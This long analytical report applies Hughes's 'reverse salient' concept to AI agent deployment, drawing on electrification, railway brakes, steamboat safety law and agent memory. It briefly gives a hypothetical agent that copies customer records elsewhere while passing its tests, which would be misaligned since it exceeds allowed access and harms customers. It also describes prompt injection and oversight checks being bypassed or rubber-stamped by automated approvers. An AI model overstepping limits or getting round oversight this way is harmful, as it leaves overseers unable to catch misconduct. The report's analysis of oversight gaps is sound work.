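# Reverse salients in AI agent deployment: which parts hold agents back, and whether safety is one of them

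## Reverse salients and the parts of an AI agent

A reverse salient is a part of a technological system that has fallen behind the rest and limits what the whole can do. The term comes from the American historian of technology Thomas P. Hughes, who gave it a chapter in *Networks of power*, his 1983 history of electrification between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on that book, describes inventors and firms who watched closely for whatever blocked the next advance and then gave it most of their attention. Other scholars have since applied the idea to missiles, plastics, mobile music and personal computers, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick has applied it to artificial intelligence.

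An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. Some of the parts around the model improve more slowly than the model, and some of these slower parts exist for safety, such as a person who approves risky actions or a law that requires a human in charge. When a safety part falls behind, a company can wait for it or respond in several other ways, and which of these happens is an empirical question. Hughes's idea of the reverse salient is useful mainly for making that question precise.

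### What Hughes meant

Hughes took the image from the First World War. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he recalled a college teacher who had described a deep German penetration of the French line at Verdun as a reverse salient. The bulge endangered an otherwise even line, so the French concentrated on correcting it. (Soldiers on either side would normally call this a salient.) Hughes liked the image's irregularity. A front moves forward in some places and back in others. Because "the reverse salient has to be behind something," as he said, an observer can see that one stretch lags only by looking at the whole front.

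In Hughes's use, the line is a system that people have assembled to reach some goal, such as cheap electric light or accurate naval gunfire. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted utility management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion among the components of electric power, along with turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids. Any of these can lag. Elmer Sperry, an inventor whose biography Hughes wrote, found that established manufacturers would rarely drop a product line they had invested in to take up an unrelated device, so he often had to create a business to make and sell what he invented.

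TU Delft's *Systems approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides that teaches Hughes's scheme, describes a reverse salient as a vague set of nuisances, such as traffic congestion, that different people may interpret differently. To attack it, they have to restate it as a *critical problem*, a specific problem that engineers or managers can solve. They can restate congestion as a shortage of road or as a missing toll, and those two problems go to different people with different tools. The same thing can happen with agents. If people approve an agent's actions without reading them, one team may decide the critical problem is that approval requests come too often, and another that each request is too hard to understand. The first team can solve its problem and still leave the requests as hard to understand as before.

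### Edison's copper and the iron ship

The best-known example in Hughes's work shows how solving a critical problem can leave the lag in place. Thomas Edison's early stations supplied direct current at the low voltage his lamps used. Delivering a lot of power at low voltage takes a large current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the mains had to be thick. According to *Engineering Wonders of the World*, an old engineering book for general readers, this limits the two-wire arrangement to very short distances. Doubling the length of a line also quadruples the copper it needs, because the wires are twice as long and need twice the cross-section to keep the same resistance.

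Edison's remedy was the three-wire system. It joins two dynamos in series and runs a third, neutral wire from the point between them. The two outer wires then stand at twice the lamp voltage, while each lamp sits between one outer wire and the neutral and still gets the voltage it needs. With the lamps balanced between the two sides, the outer wires carry half the current for the same power. Half the current produces a quarter of the heat in a given wire, so wires of a quarter the cross-section will do for the same loss. If the neutral is as thick as the others, the new line uses three wires at a quarter of the old size where the old line used two at full size:

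(3 × 1/4) / 2 = 0.375

This saves about 62% of the copper. *Power distribution for electric railroads*, an old text, likewise reports a large saving in copper with no loss of efficiency. But because the copper needed rises with the square of distance, the same weight of metal now reaches only about 1.6 times as far (the square root of 1/0.375), which is a real improvement for a city district but not much help to a town thirty miles away.

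Edison also tried other arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) retell the episode from Hughes in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, and say these measures helped but did not remove the reverse salient. Alternating current removed it, because a transformer can raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near the lamps, and at ten times the voltage a line needs a hundredth of the copper for the same loss. But alternating current was a different system that competed with Edison's. Hughes called inventions that correct a lag inside an existing system conservative, and inventions that start a new system radical. Edison had in effect asked how to use less copper in a direct-current network, and he answered that well. Solving the broader problem of supplying cheap power at a distance required giving up the direct-current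 network.

In the second example, which concerns ships, the lagging part had not changed. From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced sails with steam and wood with iron, and later added electric motors and lights. Each change made sense on its own, but together they filled the ship with magnetic fields. The magnetic compass, which had worked well on wooden ships, now responded to the hull and the motors as well as to the earth. Better guns and powder had also lengthened firing ranges, and a small error in heading makes a long shot miss by more than a short one. So the compass became less accurate just as gunners came to need more accuracy. Sperry and several rivals, funded by a naval arms race, worked on the problem and by the eve of the First World War had developed the gyrocompass, which finds north from the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

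Hughes drew a general model from this, in which deliberate improvements to some components cause unintended malfunctions in others. This is probably the most useful idea in his work for thinking about agents. Like the compass, a human reviewer who is exactly as careful as three years ago can still become the lagging part through no fault of their own, because the volume of work has grown or the errors in it have become harder to see.

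### Near neighbours, and a way to measure the gap

Hughes considered the word *bottleneck* and rejected it as too rigid and too simple. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but they differ in two ways. First, a bottleneck is the step that currently limits a system's output, whether or not anyone needs more. A bakery's oven may be its slowest step, but if the bakery already sells all the bread its customers want, it has no reason to buy another. The oven becomes a reverse salient when the owner wants to supply a second town. Second, a bottleneck concerns rate of flow, while a reverse salient can concern quality, as with the faulty compass, which did not slow the ship down.

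In work from 1969 and 1976, the economist Nathan Rosenberg wrote of technological imbalances, in which one component of a machine or an operation holds back the others, and of *focusing devices*, which direct inventors to one problem out of the many they might have chosen. Dedehayir and Mäkinen think Rosenberg's version works well for purely technical or economic analysis but less well where organisations and institutions are among the parts. Focusing devices and reverse salients are also worth keeping apart because a focusing device is defined by its effect on people's attention, and a reverse salient by the state of the system. A reverse salient normally attracts attention, but the Delft slides allow for one that is "slumbering". This could happen with safety parts in particular. Users notice a slow model every day, but oversight could fall well behind what an agent can do and nobody may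 notice for months, until something goes wrong.

Hughes told stories and did not measure. Dedehayir and Mäkinen tried to supply a measure, the performance gap. Pick one unit of performance that applies to both the leading part and the lagging part, and subtract:

gap(t) = performance of the leading part at time t − performance of the lagging part at time t

They applied this to personal computers between 1996 and 2006, suspecting that games lagged behind the hardware. For processors, they compared the speed of Intel and AMD chips (161 data points) with the minimum speed that games required (1,207 points). For graphics, they compared the memory on NVIDIA and ATI graphics processors (88 points) with the minimum graphics memory required (1,083 points). Game requirements trailed the hardware in both comparisons throughout the period. The processor gap widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300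 MHz, and then narrowed. The graphics gap kept growing until the end of the period. Hughes had made a similar observation in 1985, when he told American Heritage that Apple had pushed the Macintosh ahead of the available software.

The results are less straightforward than they look, for two reasons. First, a game's minimum requirement is a commercial decision, and publishers may keep it low so that people with two-year-old computers can still buy the game. The lag would then be a commercial strategy rather than a failure. Dedehayir and Mäkinen think this is plausible, but add that their study is too narrow to settle causes. Second, the graphics gap grows partly because it is measured by subtraction, while graphics memory tends to double. If games need 8 MB when cards have 32 MB, and later need 32 MB when cards have 128 MB, the gap grows from 24 MB to 96 MB even though the ratio stays at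 four. A ratio would have been a better measure, as it would be for anything that grows exponentially, including much of AI.

A more basic obstacle for agents is that no single unit measures both how capable a model is and how well a person supervises it. Each part therefore needs its own measure, such as the hours a change waits for review or the share of approval requests that people accept, and comparing how far different parts lag is mostly guesswork.

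### Two objections

A historian who knows that alternating current won can easily see that distance was Edison's great weakness. It is much harder to pick out the lagging part while events are under way, and the concept has little practical value if it works only in hindsight. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker raised a general form of this worry in the 1980s. They held that technical development looks like a roughly straight line only through "retrospective distortion", according to page-by-page reading notes, Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*. Joerges (1999), *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, a critical reading of the research field that Hughes helped to found, adds an example from electrification, Hughes's own subject. It draws on David Nye's history of electricity in America to describe the early years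 as a muddle of incompatible ventures, speculation and public light shows, which companies and governments later tidied up in their official histories. If few of those people were building an integrated network, it is hard to say what the lagging part was behind.

Hughes did once name a reverse salient in advance, when he gave nuclear waste disposal as a current example in the 1985 interview. He was right that disposal lagged, and it continued to lag, but American reactors ran for decades afterwards with their spent fuel stored at the plants. So it seems possible to identify a lag as it happens, at least when it is large. Predicting that the lag will hold the system back is a separate and riskier claim, and the one that matters for AI safety.

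The objection about goals goes deeper, because a part lags only relative to what the system is for, and somebody has to say what that is. Joerges complains that writers on large technical systems have taken the managerial view of the system-builders and treat users mostly as abstractions such as demand, risk or regulation. To show what this view misses, Joerges imagines herding a couple of hundred premodern people into an Airbus. The plane could not fly safely, because the passengers would lack the habits and composure that modern travellers bring on board without thinking about it. Users do part of the system's work, and they can also refuse to do it.

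Whether something counts as a reverse salient can depend on the goal, as London's electricity supply shows. Early in the twentieth century greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 different types of supply system, with ten frequencies among them, while Chicago had a single consolidated system with lower costs. Hughes traced the difference to legislation, dating from 1882 onwards, that kept electrical supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties. He found nothing wrong with British science or British engineers. The Institution of Electrical Engineers protested against boundaries "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". For engineers who wanted cheap power, the law was the reverse salient, but for people who valued local control it worked as intended, since a council cannot regulate or buy out a network that runs far beyond its borders.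 Hughes himself, in the interview, called it a culture defending itself.

Whether safety is a reverse salient also depends on whose goal is being considered. Dedehayir and Mäkinen review a study of PVC plastic in which the successive reverse salients include the health of people exposed to factory effluent and the finding that vinyl chloride causes cancer. These were obstacles to selling more PVC, but the exposed workers and neighbours would have described them differently. With agents, a vendor who wants more tasks finished per hour will see an approval step as the lagging part, while a customer who wants no files deleted by mistake may think that the approval step works fine and the agent's judgment is lagging. I see no neutral way to settle this, so it is sensible to state the goal, and whose it is, each time someone calls a part a reverse salient.

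### The parts of a deployed agent

A company might ask an agent to fix a fault in its billing software. The *model* reads the request and anything else in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, and produces the next step as text. If the job outgrows the window, the agent needs another kind of *memory*, such as notes in a file or a summary of earlier work, and it can make mistakes if the notes leave something out.

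The model can affect the world only through *tools*. A tool call is a single action an agent takes outside its own text, such as running a command or sending an email. Fixing the billing fault might take a hundred tool calls, and small error rates compound over a run that long. Tools also bring in text that other people wrote, which exposes the agent to *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in what it reads are meant to divert it from its user's task. A customer complaint in the billing database could contain such instructions.

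*Verification* means checking whether an agent's finished work is correct. Here the company might run automated tests and have a programmer read the changes. *Oversight* means people or software watching, approving or stopping what the agent does along the way. Its most familiar form is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve the agent's next action before it runs. An agent can pass one and fail the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. For example, it might copy customer records somewhere they should never go, then produce a correct billing fix. The fix would pass its tests, but someone watching the tool calls might have caught the copying.

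An agent also operates within an *organisation* and a body of *law*. The company decides who may run agents, on which machines, and who answers for any damage. The model's developer decides what testing comes before release. Legislatures and regulators may require that a human be able to intervene. Hughes would have counted all of these as components. The notes on Fandom quote a 1987 chapter in which he said that people, besides inventing and designing technological systems, complete the loop between how a system performs and what it is supposed to achieve, and so correct its errors. People who oversee agents do much the same job. This suggests why automating oversight differs from automating typing, since the person who approves an action is there partly to notice when the goal itself is wrong.

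Oversight, release testing and legal duties are safety components. Verification is a mixed case because buyers want correct billing software whether or not they care about safety, so it has commercial funding that those three may lack. Memory and tool use mainly affect capability, although an agent that forgets an instruction not to touch the live database is also a safety problem.

### How much a slow part costs

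Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what it is worth to speed up one part of a job while the others stay as they were. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and the arithmetic applies to any sequence of work. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share *p* of it becomes *s* times faster, and the remaining 1 − p does not change. The new time is (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall speedup is

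S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing takes 80% of the time in a programming job and checking takes 20%, an agent that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so the job gets done about 3.6 times faster. Making the writing a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup to about 4.8. Even instant writing could not raise it above 5, because checking would still take 20% of the original time.

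Checking now takes 71% of the job (0.2 out of 0.28), up from 20%, although the checkers have not slowed down. The compass example followed the same pattern. Before the agent arrived, a company that skipped checking entirely would have finished 1.25 times as fast. With the agent, it would finish 3.5 times as fast (0.28 against 0.08). The pressure to cut checking can therefore rise even if nobody has become more reckless.

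The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size. If an agent's code takes longer to check, raising checking from 0.2 to 0.3, the speedup drops from 3.6 to about 2.6. The formula also treats the job as a single sequence of steps, whereas one programmer can have several agents writing at once and spend the whole day checking. That arrangement gets close to the ceiling of five jobs in the time of one, but can't exceed it while each job still needs the same checking from the same person. Most importantly, the formula counts checking only as delay and has no term for the errors it catches. It can therefore show where there will be pressure to cut checking, but not whether cutting it would be a mistake.

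### Four things that can happen to a safety component

A company under that pressure can respond in several ways. This report uses four terms for the results so that the later cases can be compared. The terms are working definitions and do not come from Hughes.

- A safety component *binds* when deployment waits until it is good enough.
- *Replaced* means that a cheaper substitute, usually automated, takes over the component's job.
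- *Bypassed* means that deployment goes ahead without it.
- *Relaxed* applies to a safety requirement that someone lowers or puts off because it cannot yet be met.

Only the first makes safety a reverse salient in the full sense of a part that holds back the whole. It is also the hardest to establish. A delay proves little by itself, since products slip for many reasons and safety is a flattering explanation to give. Good evidence would show that the product was otherwise ready, that it had a specific safety shortfall, and that it was released once the shortfall was fixed.

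Whether a substitute replaces a check or bypasses it depends on how well the substitute works. A program that approves an agent's actions in place of a person has replaced the person if it catches most of what the person would have caught. If it approves nearly everything, the company has in practice bypassed the check, even though the check still exists in name. Telling the two apart requires error rates, which companies do not always publish. Relaxing a requirement, unlike bypassing it, changes the requirement itself, as when a legislature postpones a deadline. A firm that ignores a deadline still in force has bypassed it.

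One component can pass through more than one of these. Operators of existing nuclear reactors bypassed the waste disposal problem for as long as they had room to store waste at the plants. A permission prompt may hold an agent back at first, because the agent can't continue until someone clicks, and then be replaced by an automatic approver once the delays become too much of a problem.

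## Railway brakes and steamboat safety valves

American railroads put air brakes on nearly all their passenger trains within about ten years of the first trial in 1868, but took more than thirty years to do the same for freight trains. The same companies ran both and the brake worked on the same principle, so the difference is a good test of the hypothesis that a safety device spreads quickly when it also raises output, and otherwise spreads only after an accident, a law or a liability rule.

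### Stopping a train by hand

Before power brakes, the engineer whistled for brakemen to turn a brake wheel on each car, which pressed iron shoes against the car's wheels. On freight trains, the men did this from the roofs. Each man could turn only one brake wheel at a time, so a heavier train needed more men or more room to stop. A train going 30 miles an hour rarely stopped in less than 1,600 feet. Invention & Technology's *"St. George" Westinghouse* describes a New York Central express that came upon a wrecked freight train on the drawbridge at Wappinger Creek. The brakemen jumped to their brake wheels, but the express had hardly slowed when it hit the freight train's oil cars, and thirty people died.

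George Westinghouse's first air brake cut the average stop from 30 miles an hour to about 500 feet. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a railroad could use the improvement in either of two ways. It could keep to 30 miles an hour and stop in less than a third of the distance, or it could speed up until the train again needed 1,600 feet:

30 × √(1,600/500) ≈ 54 miles an hour

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because brake shoes grip less well at high speed. But railways could clearly use the same device for more safety, more speed, or some of each.

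### How the automatic air brake works

In the 1868 version, a steam-driven pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank. To stop, the engineer let air from the tank into a pipe running the length of the train, and the air pushed a piston under each car that set the brakes. Railroads called this the straight-air brake. It needed pressure in the pipe to work, so if a hose burst or the train broke in two, the air escaped and the cars behind the break had no power brake.

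Westinghouse's automatic brake, developed from 1872 onwards, made a loss of pressure apply the brakes. Each car got its own small air tank and a *triple valve*, which connects the tank, the train pipe and the brake cylinder. It works as follows:

1. While the train runs, the locomotive keeps the pipe full of compressed air. The triple valve lets this air fill the car's tank and leaves the brake cylinder open to the atmosphere, so the brakes are off.
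2. To stop, the engineer lets some air out of the pipe. The pressure in the pipe is now lower than in the tank, and the difference moves a piston inside the triple valve.
3. The piston closes the cylinder's outlet and connects the tank to the cylinder. Air stored on the car itself then sets the brakes.
4. To release them, the engineer restores the pressure in the pipe. The piston moves back, the cylinder empties and the tank refills.

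If the train breaks in two, the pipe loses its air and the brakes come on automatically in both halves. American sales of the straight-air brake had almost ended by 1878.

Nearly all American passenger trains had changed to air brakes by 1877, according to *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984). By 1889, 23,540 of the country's 25,665 passenger cars had the automatic version, but fewer than 8% of its roughly one million freight cars did.

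### Why freight trains waited

A passenger train usually stayed with one company, which could fit the brake to all its cars and benefit at once. Freight cars travelled across the continent on other companies' lines. If a railroad paid for brakes on its own freight cars, those cars would often run in another company's train alongside cars with no air pipe, which cut off the air to every car behind them. Usselman argues that most railroads adopted the freight brake only after they had worked out how to make technical decisions as an industry.

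The exceptions support this. Several western railroads, including the Central Pacific and the Northern Pacific, adopted freight air brakes early. They had long mountain descents, where hand braking was hardest, and exchanged fewer cars with other lines. Common ownership also made it easier for western companies to act together. By 1891, 75% to 80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes, according to notes published by Stanford University.

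Managers also doubted that faster freight trains would be profitable. The economic historian Albert Fishlow later calculated that air brakes had raised productivity much less than improvements such as steel rails, and suggested that the railroads had been rational to delay. Usselman accepts that this may be right in hindsight, but concludes from the managers' letters that they did not fully understand the economics at the time.

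The brake also did not yet work properly on long trains. The Master Car Builders' Association, in which railroad officers set common standards, ran trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887 with trains of up to fifty cars. In the first year's emergency stops, the drop in pressure took about 20 seconds to reach the fiftieth car. The front of the train braked hard while the back was still rolling, so the rear cars slammed into those ahead. The association's committee declined to recommend any existing brake.

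Westinghouse returned in May 1887 with a *quick-action* triple valve, which passed the signal along faster by releasing air from the pipe at every car. The delay fell to about six seconds, but the shocks got worse. They threw observers the length of the last car, and at least one broke a leg. The new valve had also made each brake stronger, and the shock depends roughly on the braking rate multiplied by the delay. For example, a car braking hard enough to stop from 20 miles an hour in 200 feet loses about 9 miles an hour in six seconds. If the last car is still coasting, it is then moving about 9 miles an hour faster than the first, less any difference the couplings have absorbed.

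The committee concluded that the best freight brake would use air with electrically operated valves, which could act on all the cars at once. The rival Carpenter brake worked this way and had performed ideally, but it failed completely in its last test when a wire broke. Westinghouse thought electrical parts would not survive on freight cars that stood for weeks in remote sidings. Within about three months he had enlarged the air pipe and altered the valve, which cut the delay to around two and a half seconds. On the same rough calculation, the difference in speed falls to under 4 miles an hour. That autumn he took a fifty-car train on tour, and it stopped from 20 miles an hour in 200 feet or less without a shock.

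In June 1888 the committee specified what a freight brake had to do, such as stopping fifty empty cars within 200 feet from 20 miles an hour. It left the choice of maker open but required that the hoses connect with Westinghouse's. The trials had turned a vague complaint about rough stops into what Hughes would call a critical problem, and they gave the railroads a standard they could adopt together. The railroads had kept running freight trains in the meantime by keeping men on the roofs to work the brakes by hand, which this report calls bypassing the missing brake.

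### Couplers and the Safety Appliance Act

Coupling freight cars was also dangerous. With the usual link-and-pin coupler, a man stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped a pin through it. McDonald (1993) says in the government history *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 killed. Automatic couplers, such as the one developed by Ely Janney, locked when the cars met, so nobody had to stand between them.

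The danger cost the railroads little. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, explains that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatally injured workers, or their families, recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's pay.

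Railroads began to fit the new couplers and freight brakes after 1888, but slowly. Lorenzo Coffin, a railroad commissioner in Iowa, had been campaigning for both, and the unions wanted a law. In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It gave railroads in interstate commerce until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and to put power brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control each train, with a penalty of $100 for each violation. A railroad that had enough braked cars could refuse other companies' unbraked ones, which addressed the problem of wandering cars. The act also stopped railroads from arguing that a worker injured by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

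The law allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission to extend the deadline. The railroads asked for more time, many of them blaming the depression of the mid-1890s. The commission relaxed the requirements for two and a half years, and they took full effect on 1 August 1900.

The casualty figures in this table come from McDonald, with rates calculated from the number of trainmen employed.

| Year | Killed while coupling or uncoupling | Injured | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
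| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate fell by a third in the first year, long before any deadline for couplers. The depression probably explains some of that drop, since there was less traffic. The best evidence that the law worked is the injury rate, which fell by 60% between 1899 and 1901, just as the extended deadline arrived. Deaths then rose for a few years. The trade journal that published the figures suspected that better reporting caused the rise, though it is hard to see why that would affect deaths more than injuries.

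### Armagh and the British law of 1889

In Britain, by contrast, many passenger trains already had continuous brakes, which the driver could apply along the whole train, but some of these were not automatic. The Board of Trade, which regulated railways, had urged companies in 1877 to settle on a suitable brake, and its inspectors repeatedly recommended automatic brakes in their reports, but it had no power to compel the companies. In a parliamentary question recorded by Hansard in June 1889, Francis Channing said that 18% of English rolling stock had no continuous brake and another 22% had brakes that fell short of the Board's conditions. The minister replied that the facts were practically as stated.

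Channing was speaking six days after the accident at Armagh, in the north of Ireland. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), a transcript of the official inquiry, describes an excursion train of 15 vehicles, full of Sunday school children, that stalled just short of the top of a long hill. The driver had earlier objected to taking so many vehicles. The railway's chief clerk had the train divided so the engine could take it on in two parts. But the train had a non-automatic vacuum brake, which stopped working on the rear ten vehicles once they were uncoupled. Only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels then held them. When the engine moved back slightly, the ten vehicles rolled about a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next train. By the time of the inquiry's report, 78 people had died.

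The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because uncoupling the train would have applied it. He also recommended *block signalling*, which keeps a train out of a section of line until the one ahead has left it. The line instead separated trains by time, and the second train had set off about 20 minutes after the first. Block signalling would have held the second train at Armagh station, where the crash would have been less severe. Hansard also records another member of Parliament asking, a month after the accident, whether the company used block signalling on only 23 of its 518 miles.

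On 30 August, 79 days after the accident, the UK Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt block signalling and fit all passenger trains with continuous brakes that applied themselves if anything broke. It also let companies borrow to pay for the work. The brake rules did not cover goods trains. Railway workers waited another eleven years for the *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900*, which let the Board make rules about the dangers of their jobs.

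### Steamboats and the safety valve

A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler when the pressure passes a set limit. A steamboat crew that wanted more power could hold the valve shut or add weight to it, and many stories of early American steamboats describe crews doing this during races. Most of the evidence is indirect. An early city panel, described in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, proposed giving each boiler two safety valves and locking one to prevent tampering, but the state legislature ignored the proposal. Later federal law, in U.S. Congress' *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, set a punishment for obstructing a safety valve. The proposal and the law suggest that crews did tamper with valves, but they don't show how common it was. The best-documented case here happened on a locomotive. In 1831 a fireman in South Carolina reportedly held the valve down because the noise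 annoyed him, and the boiler exploded and killed him.

The evidence is firmer for a less dramatic shortcut. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical history of boats on the western rivers, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) found that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. Crews kept generating steam during stops because building up pressure again took time. But the pumps that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal.

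Congress first acted in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The act required judges to appoint inspectors, who would examine a boat "when called upon for that purpose" and give its owner a certificate. It also let prosecutors charge a captain with manslaughter. After the *Reindeer* exploded, a court held that failing to order the safety valve raised during a stop could support such a charge. But the inspections were weak, and people still disagreed about what made boilers explode. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to run good experiments on this, but only 500 separate copies of its report were printed.

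The law the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 was much tougher. It set up nine supervising inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*) and barred passenger steamboats from receiving a licence until they met its requirements. This was the clearest attempt in either industry to make safety a condition of operating. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers resisted a boiler safety device that the Treasury introduced under the act.

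Langlois and colleagues calculated explosions per person-mile, counting both passengers and crew. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 23 explosions per billion person-miles in 1834–38 and 10 in 1839–43. The rate had already been falling since the 1820s, and they credit the 1838 law with no effect of its own. They do find a sharp initial effect from the 1852 law. The average fell from about 8 in 1848–52 to 2.4 in 1853–57, and the death rate fell by about four fifths, then roughly doubled in 1858–60.

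Some of the improvement came from better equipment. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor" pump, which had its own engine and could feed the boiler while the boat stood still. Crews could then keep steam up at the dock with much less danger.

### How well the hypothesis fits

The doctor pump made a profitable habit safer, so the hypothesis predicts that it would spread. The passenger air brake also fits, although passengers' fear of wrecks gave railroads another reason to buy it. The opposite case is a device that Westinghouse designed to apply the brakes when a car left the rails. It hung so close to the track that loose objects set it off and stopped trains needlessly, and the railroads gave it up.

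The Armagh accident fits particularly well because a non-automatic continuous brake already lets a driver run fast and stop quickly. The automatic version mostly adds protection for the rare occasions when a train separates. British companies that had the simpler brake could gain little output by replacing it, and many did so only after a disaster and a law. But American railroads made much the same change in the 1870s without a federal law, perhaps partly because Westinghouse's automatic brake also stopped trains sooner than his earlier straight-air brake.

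Freight is the main problem for the hypothesis. Aldrich says that the new brakes and couplers raised productivity as well as safety, yet most freight cars lacked them in 1889. A better version would be that a safety device spreads quickly when the company paying for it expects to gain from it and doesn't have to wait for other companies to adopt it first. That accounts for the western railroads and explains why the 1893 act could help even where the equipment was worth having, since it got the railroads to adopt it at about the same time.

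Liability seems to have improved safety more broadly than rules about particular devices. In 1908 Congress made it much easier for railroad workers to win damages, and Aldrich estimates that the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Large companies set up safety departments, and the death rate among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910.

The objection that railroads used better brakes to run faster and heavier trains is partly right. According to an air-brake manual by International Correspondence Schools (1913), passenger trains had become longer, heavier, faster and more frequent, and each increase made the existing brakes comparatively less effective. Aldrich's figures for American trainmen also support the objection. Between 1895 and 1901, deaths from coupling and from the falls and overhead obstructions associated with braking dropped from 3.64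 to 2.81 per thousand. Yet deaths from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35 per thousand, even for men who no longer had to stand between the cars, so deaths from everything else, including collisions and derailments, must have risen from 2.81 to 4.54. Traffic was recovering from the depression in those years, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

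## Memory: agents that lose track of long work

Memory mainly affects what an agent can do, so whoever pays to improve it gets a more useful agent straight away. That gives developers the same kind of reason to improve it that railroads had to put air brakes on passenger trains. In 2025 memory looked like one of the weakest parts of an agent, and Ethan Mollick has named it as the next bottleneck. By late 2026 the best agents could keep a simulated shop running for a year, apparently helped by better ways to store and look up notes. Keeping knowledge in notes has its own safety problems, though they may be easier to manage than those of a model that keeps learning.

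### How an agent remembers

Suppose a company tells its billing agent never to restart the server on the last day of the month. Whether that instruction is still intact a few weeks later depends on where the agent keeps it.

At first it sits in the context window, along with everything else the agent has recently read and written. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Models also tend to use long texts less reliably than short ones, and can overlook an instruction that is still in the window.

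When the window fills up, the software around the model has to make room. It can drop the oldest text, which loses the instruction entirely, or have the model write a summary and carry on from that. A summary forces the model to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives twenty summaries in a row is

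0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Real summaries probably retain details that look important better than this, and retain the rest worse. They would therefore be more likely to lose a rule that matters only one day a month, since it can look unimportant the rest of the time.

The agent can instead write the rule in a file and read the file at the start of each session. This preserves the exact wording for as long as the file exists, but it works only if the agent writes the rule down, rereads it and corrects it when the rule changes. Notes also tend to leave out the circumstances, and "Don't restart the server" is much less useful without the reason or the date.

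With thousands of notes, the agent can't read them all, so it needs retrieval. Software turns each note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the agent's query and returns the notes that score highest on a measure such as cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An agent that searches for how to install a database update may get back several notes about databases and nothing about the end of the month, with no sign that anything is missing.

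The remaining option is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that developers normally freeze before release. A cheap way to do this, known as LoRA, leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, the correction holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The agent could then apply the rule without looking it up. But training on new material can damage old skills, and nobody can read the rule in the weights or delete it from them.

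### A score of zero

The best-known evidence that memory lagged comes from *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close AI came to matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and scored two OpenAI models with tasks adapted from psychological tests. To test long-term storage, for example, an examiner might ask the AI about something from the day before, such as the name of someone it met or the ending of a novel draft it read.

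GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Seven of the ten abilities improved, including mathematics, which rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, and reasoning, which rose from 0 to 7. Speed did not change. Retrieval, which here means recalling what the model learned in training, stayed at 4 because both models could produce ideas fluently but often made up facts. Long-term storage stayed at 0 and was the only ability on which GPT-5 scored no points. This makes storage a clear reverse salient, and Hendrycks and colleagues called it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to human-level AI.

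Equal weighting is open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the same scores in ways that do not let strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

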